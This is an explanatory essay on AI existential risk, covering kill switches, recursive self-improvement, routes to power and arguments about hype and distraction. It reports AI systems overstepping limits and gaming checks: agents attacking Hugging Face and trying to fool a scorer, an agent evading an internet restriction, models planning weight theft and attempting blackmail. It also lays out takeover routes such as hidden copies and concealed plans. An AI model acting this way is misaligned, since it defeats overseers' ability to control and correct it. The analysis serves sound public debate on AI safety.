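Other companies sell off switches to their customers. The software company MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch", for example, lets an operator stop anything from a single request to every agent on a company's account, and blocks the passwords and permissions the agents need. This could work well against a faulty agent inside one business, but it can't stop a copy of the model running elsewhere.

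Some lawmakers have tried to make such controls compulsory. Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* reports that a Senate bill with an "emergency button" followed in September. The House bill was still in committee in mid-September. The British government rejected a similar proposal, arguing that blocking AI models in Britain wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere, according to the summary in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*.

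### Would anyone press the button?

An off switch only helps if someone is willing to use it. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to do so, even when the switch is trivial to build, because shutting down a system costs them money and gives competitors an advantage. Customers may object too. Once hospitals, banks or power companies rely on a model, turning it off could itself cause an emergency. Nitzberg adds that whoever is in charge may have to decide before they have all the facts.

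Conitzer argues that schemes that rely on an AI accepting human orders work only if people can tell when the AI has become dangerous and then act on that judgement, instead of enjoying its benefits for a little longer. Yudkowsky and Soares think companies have already failed to do this. They say that when models planned to steal their own weights in experiments, companies found reasons to dismiss each case, such as the model's incompetence or the artificial set-up.

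The pauses of 2026 are evidence against the bleakest version of this view. In August, OpenAI announced it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its post *Path to Astra* says it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. That month, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

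In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped an agent's training run after the agent got past a restriction on its internet access. The company also paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

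The companies lost time through these decisions and, in the last case, a product launch. This shows that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure, at least after a public scandal. But OpenAI and Anthropic were stopping work they controlled, in response to incidents they had noticed. An AI that wanted to stay on would have a strong reason to avoid causing such an incident before it had a copy of itself elsewhere.

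## Would it become superintelligent, and would intelligence give it power?

Nobody knows whether anyone will build a superintelligence, but AI is improving quickly and already helps to build its own successors. To gain power, a superintelligence would need ways to act in the world as well as intelligence, and people are already giving AI some of these.

### Why chatbots seem to have stood still

The politics students of 2026 didn't think AI had improved much. They had used chatbots since soon after ChatGPT came out, and they felt that GPT-4 could already do most of what they wanted in 2023, apart from making pictures and videos. They expected new versions to bring small improvements, like each year's new iPhone. They were even less impressed when they learned that computers were already beating everyone at chess about ten years before they were born.

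People who use AI only for tasks that older models already did well would miss most of the progress. As an invented example, suppose a student asks 20 homework questions, and a model from 2023 gets 18 right while a model from 2026 gets all 20. The new model seems slightly better. On 20 jobs that would each take a professional a whole day, the old model might complete none and the new one 15, but a student who only asks about homework wouldn't see that difference.

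The students may also have raised their standards without noticing. Their instructor suggests that people ask more of a chatbot at 19 than they did at 16, so a much better model can seem to fail about as often. Building software with Claude Code might have shown them what had changed, but few had ever written a program, and most concluded that programming was easier than they had realised. They did accept that AI had improved a lot since GPT-2, a model from 2019 that they tried in class.

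### Longer tasks, weaker judgement

METR's time horizon measures progress on work that a program can check, using tasks hard enough to separate new models from old ones. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours and 49 minutes in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that about a year later, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person a working week. Faisal puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from one week to ten in a year.

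A model with a one-week horizon still fails at half of the week-long tasks, and its horizon can be much shorter if it has to succeed more often. Opus 4.5's horizon fell to 27 minutes when the model had to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers work that calls for judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored the designs found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links these results to how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm,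 as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

Mathematics suits this kind of training well because a program can check a proof line by line. In November, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the problem that Minsky's imaginary machine used up the planet trying to solve. But a system that can prove this and still can't design a useful test isn't a superintelligence.

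Progress may also be slower in everyday work than on tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. The real tasks that AI could complete were much shorter than the forecasts implied. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecast. Naam thinks that tests favour neat tasks with a clear right answer, unlike most work.

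This is a serious objection to reading a one-week horizon as the ability to do a week of somebody's job. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. Employees may also give AI messier jobs as it improves, in which case their records would understate its progress, as the students' experience did.

### How AI could speed up its own development

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Some people reserve the term for its most extreme form, in which a system designs and builds its successor with no human help. The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic idea in 1965. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains how it could work at a company today:

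1. The company gives much of its coding and experimenting to its best model, so the next model arrives sooner.
2. The next model is better at research and takes over more of the work.
3. The model after that arrives sooner still, which leaves less time to check that each one is safe before it helps to build another.

The process speeds up only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose the first model takes 12 months to build, and each later model needs twice as much research as the one before. The time it takes to build each model then depends on how much every new model speeds up research:

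| Increase in research speed from each new model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 times | 16 months | 21.3 months | 28.4 months |

Progress keeps accelerating with a threefold increase but slows down with a 1.5-fold increase, even though AI makes researchers faster every time. Taken literally, the threefold case would produce an endless series of models within three years. That can't happen, because training a model and running experiments take time however clever the researcher is.

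The work that AI can't do may also limit how much it speeds up research. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other necessary work. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar point about such bottlenecks, though he adds that some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling. To go faster than that, AI would have to take over the other half too, including choosing what to study, and METR's November tests suggest it is still poor at that sort of judgement. A shortage of chips, data or good ideas could also stall the process.

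### What METR found at Anthropic

AI companies say AI has begun to improve itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and quotes a Google employee who sees "early signs of recursive self-improvement". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. But the companies sell this technology, so they have a reason to overstate its progress, and Claude's share of the progress may be smaller than its share of the code.

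Anthropic's safety policy sets a more demanding threshold, the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models hadn't reached that point. It then let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks and interview about 15 of its staff.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. The investigators wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. They were confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in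 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says the company might already have crossed its threshold by then.

Anthropic changed its position five days later. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing stating that Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than its observations of current models. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment covers a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

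METR's finding is the best outside evidence so far, but other people can't check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because the staff answered quickly and one person's speed isn't a measure of the company's.

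People still run the research at Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. The investigators saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but they changed their minds about this several times and weren't confident. A single doubling is also weak evidence of what comes next, since the pace might double again or settle at the new level.

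Forecasts therefore differ widely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026. Newport, in *The Case Against Superintelligence*, rejects the idea that superintelligence is inevitable unless people stop it.

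### Planning permission for paperclip factories

In a September 2026 commentary for CNA, *How would AI kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, argues that the paperclip story "confuses intelligence with power". Even a superintelligence, he says, would need planning permission to turn the planet into paperclip factories. If it got permission, the public would object, campaigners would go to court, and environmental activists would block the bulldozers. Walsh compares this to the growing opposition to data centres.

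The objection works against the short version of the story, which goes straight from a clever machine to a universe of paperclips. Very clever people rarely run countries, and they can be refused planning permission like anyone else. But planning rules only slow down someone who applies for permission, or whom the authorities can stop. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without asking permission. A superintelligence that foresaw protests might also keep its factories secret until nobody could block them. That leaves open how it would get that far.

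### Five routes to power

Hacking is the route to power with the best evidence, because AI agents broke into a real company in July 2026. Walsh himself mentions Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges in 2010 and probably arrived on a USB stick. Software can therefore do physical harm even to machines that aren't connected to the internet. The idea that an AI could go on to take control of armies or power grids is conjecture, and those have defenders who may have AI of their own.

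Fraudsters already persuade people to send them money, and a superintelligence could very likely do the same. In Anthropic's test with the fictional emails, Claude attempted blackmail. But persuading one person is far easier than winning over a government or a whole population, and nobody has shown that intelligence alone is enough for that.

An AI could use money to pay people to do what it can't do itself. Some writers expect a superintelligence to make a fortune on the financial markets, but this is speculative, because other traders would have powerful AI too. An AI might do better by selling its work, since models can already finish a week's worth of some kinds of programming. Walsh describes how researchers at Stanford University used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, then sent the genetic sequences to a mail-order laboratory, which posted the viruses back. The experiment cost a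 couple of hundred thousand dollars at most. So anyone with a design and some money can get a laboratory to make a virus. Walsh still thinks it would be remarkably hard to kill everyone this way, because viruses that spread easily are usually less deadly.

A model can also run as many copies at once, which no human genius can do. In July, many of OpenAI's agents found a way to work together. It is less certain that an AI could keep secret copies running outside its makers' control. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite an experiment in which a model planned to overwrite a competing model's weights with its own, but a plan made in a test doesn't show that a model could escape.

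Finally, people might simply hand power over. An AI wouldn't need to defeat anyone if companies and governments gave it control because it was cheaper or better than their staff. One of the students' main worries was that somebody would let Google's Gemini run a nuclear power plant. Companies already give AI a lot of their programming, and the conjecture is that they would go on to hand over so much that they couldn't take it back. Cappelen and colleagues think that the more widely an economy uses AI, the harder it becomes to get rid of it.

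Walsh's point therefore holds in a weaker form. Intelligence isn't power, and each of these routes takes time and could fail. But an AI could try several at once, and the last one doesn't require a hostile plan.

### The Checkpoints argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a related argument, which they call Checkpoints for Intervention. It accepts that a superintelligence could exist and could have goals that conflict with ours. But it holds that people would have several chances to prevent a catastrophe:

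1. They could choose not to build a superintelligence.
2. They could keep control of the energy, chips and other resources it needs.
3. They could stop short of automating the whole economy, so that it still needed human workers.
4. They could keep it away from weapons of mass destruction.
5. They could switch it off if it became a threat.

Steven Pinker makes the first point in his advice to anyone worried about a doomsday computer: "don't build one". The second and third points assume that an AI that depends on people for electricity and chips has a reason to keep them alive, much as we have a reason to protect the plants that produce our oxygen.

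Five independent checkpoints would make people much safer. If each had an even chance of stopping a catastrophe, all five would fail only once in 32 times. But one cause could defeat several of them. If an AI hid its plans well, people wouldn't know to cut off its resources, guard their weapons or switch it off. OpenAI didn't trace the July attack to its own agents until the attack was over.

Swoboda and colleagues think the last four checkpoints offer little protection once a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money on the markets, influence public opinion, hack into weapons systems and make backups of itself. They rely mainly on the definition of superintelligence, which covers planning and persuasion as well as solving puzzles. This makes their conclusion rather easy to reach, since a machine that is far better than people at everything will also be better at getting past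 their defences. But the definition doesn't establish whether anyone will build such a machine or whether its skill would be enough in practice.

Dividing time into before and after superintelligence also leaves out a period in between, when AI might be able to do serious harm but people could still stop it. Off switches, resource controls and limits on access to weapons should all work best then. The July attack belongs to this period, and OpenAI improved its monitoring afterwards. How much this period helps depends on how long it lasts, and fast recursive self-improvement would shorten it.

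Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in not building a superintelligence, but they give two reasons this might fail. People might not recognise a dangerous model in advance, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and nobody understands well how models work internally. Competing companies would also all have to hold back. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined it.

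The record has improved since then. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic now also waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. He wrote that AI can't yet build its successor alone but may soon be able to.

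Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could tell that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. METR's visit shows that a company can let outsiders look at sensitive data, but Anthropic chose what they could publish. A checkpoint that depends on rival companies or countries trusting each other would need stronger checks than that.

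### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues turn the problem round and ask how humanity might survive. They group the possibilities into four *survival stories*:

- *Plateau*: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because technical progress stalls.
- *Ban*: people stop anyone from building such an AI.
- *Alignment*: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
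- *Oversight*: some powerful AIs are dangerous, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Someone who thinks progress will stall is betting on a plateau. The Checkpoints argument relies mostly on a ban and on oversight.

To estimate the risk, we give each story a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, and then multiply the chances of failure. If every story has the same chance of success, the results look like this:

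| Chance that each story succeeds | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

These probabilities are only illustrations, and the method can't supply better ones. But it shows that a person can be fairly hopeful about every survival story and still end up with a risk of several per cent. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a particular story would hold if the earlier ones failed should put the total risk at 1 per cent or less, however unlikely the others seem.

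Cappelen and colleagues don't claim to have proved that any of the stories will fail. On alignment, they accept that states with conflicting goals often leave each other alone. But states keep the peace partly because each can hurt the other, and people might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They are also cautious about the suggestion that anger over lost jobs could lead to a ban. In the past, such anger has usually delayed machines rather than stopped them for good, although New Jersey still forbids drivers from pumping their own petrol. A country that banned AI would also give others a chance to get ahead.

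The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that there may be ways to survive that aren't on the list, so the method gives only an upper limit on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that the actual risk is much lower. They compare the method to working out whether a friend will come to a party. You might list illness, a better party and a babysitter who cancels, and if your friend stays at home, the reason is probably on your list.

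Dung's own example is a world with many superhuman AIs, where the aligned ones hold back the others. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story. Suppose each AI has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. With only one AI, humanity has an even chance of losing everything. If there are many and they bargain instead of fighting, about half are aligned, and we might survive with roughly half of the world's resources. But the AIs might fight, and the aligned ones might be weaker, because making an AI safe could make it less capable. The others might also find it easy to destroy humanity before anyone could stop them.

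## Is the danger science fiction, hype or a distraction?

AI companies can gain from talk of extinction, so it makes sense to be wary of their warnings, but we can't judge from their motives whether the danger is real. Critics also say that the warnings draw attention away from the harm AI does now, though experiments suggest that this doesn't happen to ordinary readers. Others think the real danger is people misusing AI. People may well do that, but a misaligned AI could be dangerous even if nobody misused it.

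### "They wouldn't build it"

The politics students of 2026 thought the companies' warnings couldn't be sincere. Their instructor summed up their reasoning as "They wouldn't build it if they think it's going to kill everyone." The people building such a machine would die too, so a company that believed its own warnings would stop.

The students suspected other motives. Talk of killer robots draws attention away from lost jobs and the environmental damage from data centres. A company that blames "rogue AI" may also avoid blame for selling a bad product.

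Their reasoning works if building the AI means certain death and not building it means safety. It is weaker if the risk is smaller and somebody else will build the AI anyway. Suppose a company thinks a careless rival is going to build a superintelligence with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that it could cut the risk to 15 per cent by joining in and developing better safety methods. It then has a reason to build something it sincerely believes might kill everyone. But if joining in only made both companies hurry, and raised the risk to 25 per cent, it should stay out.

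Anthropic gives a reason of the first kind. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company's founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and weren't confident that it would go well. The forum commenter kouteiheika scornfully quotes a passage attributed to Anthropic that calls its work "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the front.

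But every company can reason like this and believe it is the careful one. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi complains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the claim that others will go ahead regardless to rule out doing very much. Money matters too. According to Quartz, Amodei himself calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

When their instructor asked them to assume that the warnings were sincere, the students also suggested that AI leaders probably expected to develop the technology much further before it became dangerous. They thought the leaders' fear would be good news, because it might make companies stop before AI had ruined everyone else's lives.

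### What a resignation shows

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He had worked there for only four months, after a longer spell at OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares. He still has a financial interest in AI through his stake in OpenAI, but giving up shares in Anthropic as it headed for an enormous stock-market launch makes it less likely that he was trying to promote the company.

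His resignation is good evidence that he believes what he says, but weaker evidence about his former colleagues, because outsiders have to take his word for what he heard in private. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports his claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, which is the opposite of hype. He also said that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt compelled to race.

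Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet. A marketing department would be very unlikely to choose that message.

None of this shows that Coxon and Hubinger are right. People can make great sacrifices for a mistaken belief. The number of people who agree may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because a company known for worrying about AI attracts people who already worry about it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press in comments published in the Los Angeles Times that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help the companies recruit.

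Calling the danger science fiction isn't much of an argument against it either. Coxon told Mills that models which can detect when somebody is testing them used to be science fiction and are now "just a daily fact" of his work.

### Calling for a slowdown before a share sale

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down, four days after Coxon resigned. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes interpretations of the essay that range from a marketing ploy to a proposal far too weak for the danger.

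The call could have cost Anthropic money. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* explains that the banks handling the IPO might lower the price or postpone it. Amodei's warnings also predate the IPO. He told a US Senate committee in 2023 that people could misuse AI on a grand scale, and in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports. But Anthropic has marketed itself as the safety-minded company from the start, so a long record of warnings doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

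Slowing down could also help the companies in front. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new rules would cost small competitors more than they cost Anthropic. Donald Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* finds an answer in the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually get regulation because it suits them.

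The steps a company takes without waiting for its rivals are better evidence of its sincerity. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic's only unconditional commitment in September was to let in outside evaluators, while slowing down depended on other companies and governments. The training delay it announced in November is stronger evidence, though outsiders can't confirm it.

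The evaluators have connections too. The American Conservative notes that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. That is a good reason to want evaluators with no such ties. But METR concluded that Anthropic might already have crossed its own safety threshold, which we wouldn't expect from an evaluator that was favouring the company.

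### When a motive is evidence

A speaker's motives matter most when we have to rely on the speaker's word. Suppose you think there is a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI is as dangerous as an insider says. You expect insiders to give such a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 30 per cent of the time if it isn't. After hearing the warning, you should raise your estimate to about 14 per cent:

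(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.14

Now suppose you learn that the company would give the warning 90 per cent of the time whether or not the danger is real, because warnings impress investors. The warning is then no evidence of danger, and your estimate goes back to 5 per cent. It doesn't fall below 5 per cent, because a company that exaggerates for money might still be describing a real danger.

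A speaker's motives are therefore fair evidence about claims that outsiders can't check, such as what Anthropic's unreleased models can do. They are also fair evidence about Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, to the extent that it relies on his judgement or on things only his company has seen.

Motives matter much less when the argument is public, because anyone can examine the reasoning for why a paperclip maximiser would protect its goal. Bostrom published that reasoning in 2003, eighteen years before Anthropic was founded, so it can't have begun as the company's marketing.

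The same test applies to people who play the danger down. Nick Clegg, who said that AI's current problems deserve our full attention, was an executive at Meta, which also builds AI. Swoboda and colleagues point out that companies, including those in the tobacco industry, have more often minimised the risks of their products than exaggerated them.

### "Rogue AI" and faulty brakes

The students objected more specifically to the phrase "rogue AI". They knew of suicides that people had linked to chatbots, and they saw these as cases of a defective product. A carmaker that sold cars with faulty brakes couldn't excuse itself by blaming "rogue cars", and they thought AI companies were trying to make the same kind of excuse, perhaps to avoid legal liability.

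This is a good point about responsibility, but it doesn't show that an AI can't pursue a goal its makers never intended. If a tiger escapes from a zoo because someone left the gate open, the zoo is to blame, but the tiger is still hunting. Likewise, OpenAI can be responsible for the attack on Hugging Face even though its agents chose the target. Better safeguards would help in both cases, but designing good ones requires knowing what the tiger or the AI might do.

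The students' suspicion has some basis, because warning investors about a danger can give a company some protection against claims from shareholders. John Coffee, an expert on securities law at Columbia Law School, told the Hindustan Times that once regulators have signed off on the risks Anthropic discloses to investors, the company is less exposed to claims of securities fraud if a disaster happens. He called product liability a different matter, so telling investors about a danger doesn't by itself excuse a company for harming its users.

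### The Distraction Argument

The students weren't alone in thinking that talk of extinction distracts people. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* wrote that "[f]earmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in reply. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
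2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI does today.
3. So it distracts from that harm.

They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in the year after ChatGPT came out, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Technology executives were already powerful. Politicians haven't ignored present problems either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on issues such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

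The second premise is that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this sometimes happens. For example, removing biased material from training data might greatly reduce discrimination without reducing the risk of extinction. But rules and inspections could help with both, and interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while people were talking about extinction. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

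Their evidence doesn't rule out that interest in present harms would have grown even more without the talk of extinction. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, but readers can check the argument for themselves.

### Testing it with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on individual readers in three online experiments. The experiments took place in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that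 writing style wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group:

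| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. It did not recur in the larger third study. The only clearly significant change in the table is the rise of 0.18. People thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

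This is good evidence against the idea that a reader who starts worrying about extinction stops worrying about bias or misinformation. It doesn't show what happens after years of such headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from 2026, adds that the result leaves open what institutions do with their money, expertise and regulatory attention. (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also cites researchers who think that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible.)

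*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for the AI rights and accountability group AlgorithmWatch, makes the case about institutions. It reports that Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research, and that a fellowship Open Philanthropy funded placed someone with a US senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. It also argues that companies can present themselves as responsible by paying for research on superintelligence, a danger that doesn't threaten their current profits.

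Loi and colleagues also object to the argument that, because preventing extinction would protect countless future generations, even a tiny chance of doing so seems to outweigh every present injustice. They argue that people who reason this way can never treat present harms as comparably important. This is a serious objection to some philosophers, but the case for worrying about extinction doesn't depend on future generations. A 1 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people alive now amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Loi and colleagues would reply that the 1 per cent is only somebody's opinion, which is fair, but any figure close to zero is also only an opinion.

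Their examples show that people worried about extinction have money and influence. To show that this worry distracts from present harms, we would also need evidence of what the same donors and officials would otherwise have done about those harms, and the examples don't include any.

If companies want to distract the public, warning about extinction may be a poor way to do it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public action, while concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

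### Are people the real danger?

In September 2026, a few days after Amodei's essay, the technology journalist Carl Franzen published *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). He argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that if it did attack, people could fight back with other AIs. He is much more worried that people will use AI to hurt one another, and he supports political and industry cooperation to make AI safer.

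Many experts share that worry. One respondent to Field's survey wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". The Associated Press reported that many AI researchers are more afraid of people using AI to wipe out their enemies than of an AI deciding to do so itself.

Misuse of AI can also be an extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues describe how researchers easily repurposed an AI system for designing medicines to design thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known ones. So someone who thinks the main danger is people misusing AI can still take extinction seriously.

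Franzen's reasons for dismissing the danger from AI itself are weaker. The first assumes that an intelligent AI would care about people, but an AI could be superb at planning without caring about them. The second assumes that somebody has built AIs that are both safe and strong enough to win.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a more careful version, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. "Frailty" covers ignorance and bad judgement as well as selfishness and malice, in organisations as well as individuals. The argument goes like this:

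1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. So we can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. We have other good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeovers.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why this is appealing, since it probably wouldn't have happened without OpenAI's mistakes in setting up the test.

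It also shows what is wrong with the last step. To avoid the same mistakes, OpenAI has to know that agents given an impossible task may try to fool the scorer, and people learn such things by studying how AI misbehaves. Keeping powerful AI in responsible hands, as the students proposed, wouldn't have been enough either, because the agents were in the hands of the company that made them and nobody there wanted Hugging Face attacked.

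Swoboda and colleagues add that a defender of the first premise could trace any disaster back to some human failing, even if only the decision to build the machine. The premise would then be true of all technology and give no guidance about AI. People may also be unable to overcome their frailties well enough, and with a superintelligence they might get only one chance.

### Why some Americans disagreed in 2023

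The most detailed figures on why members of the public reject the warnings come from 2023. That year the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, as pandemics and nuclear war are. In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed.

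The group then asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the replies of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one reply could contain several themes.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
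| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| It is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The 8.8 per cent who mentioned control were about 30 people, or fewer than 3 per cent of everyone who took part. Some thought an AI could do only what people programmed it to do. One didn't see why people couldn't just shut off the computer.

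The wording of the statement probably explains much of the top row, since many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of them may still have wanted action on AI. Younger people were more likely than older people to mention other priorities (43.3 per cent against 27.8 per cent), and climate change came up often. The sample wasn't representative of the country, and the reasons people gave may not be their real ones.

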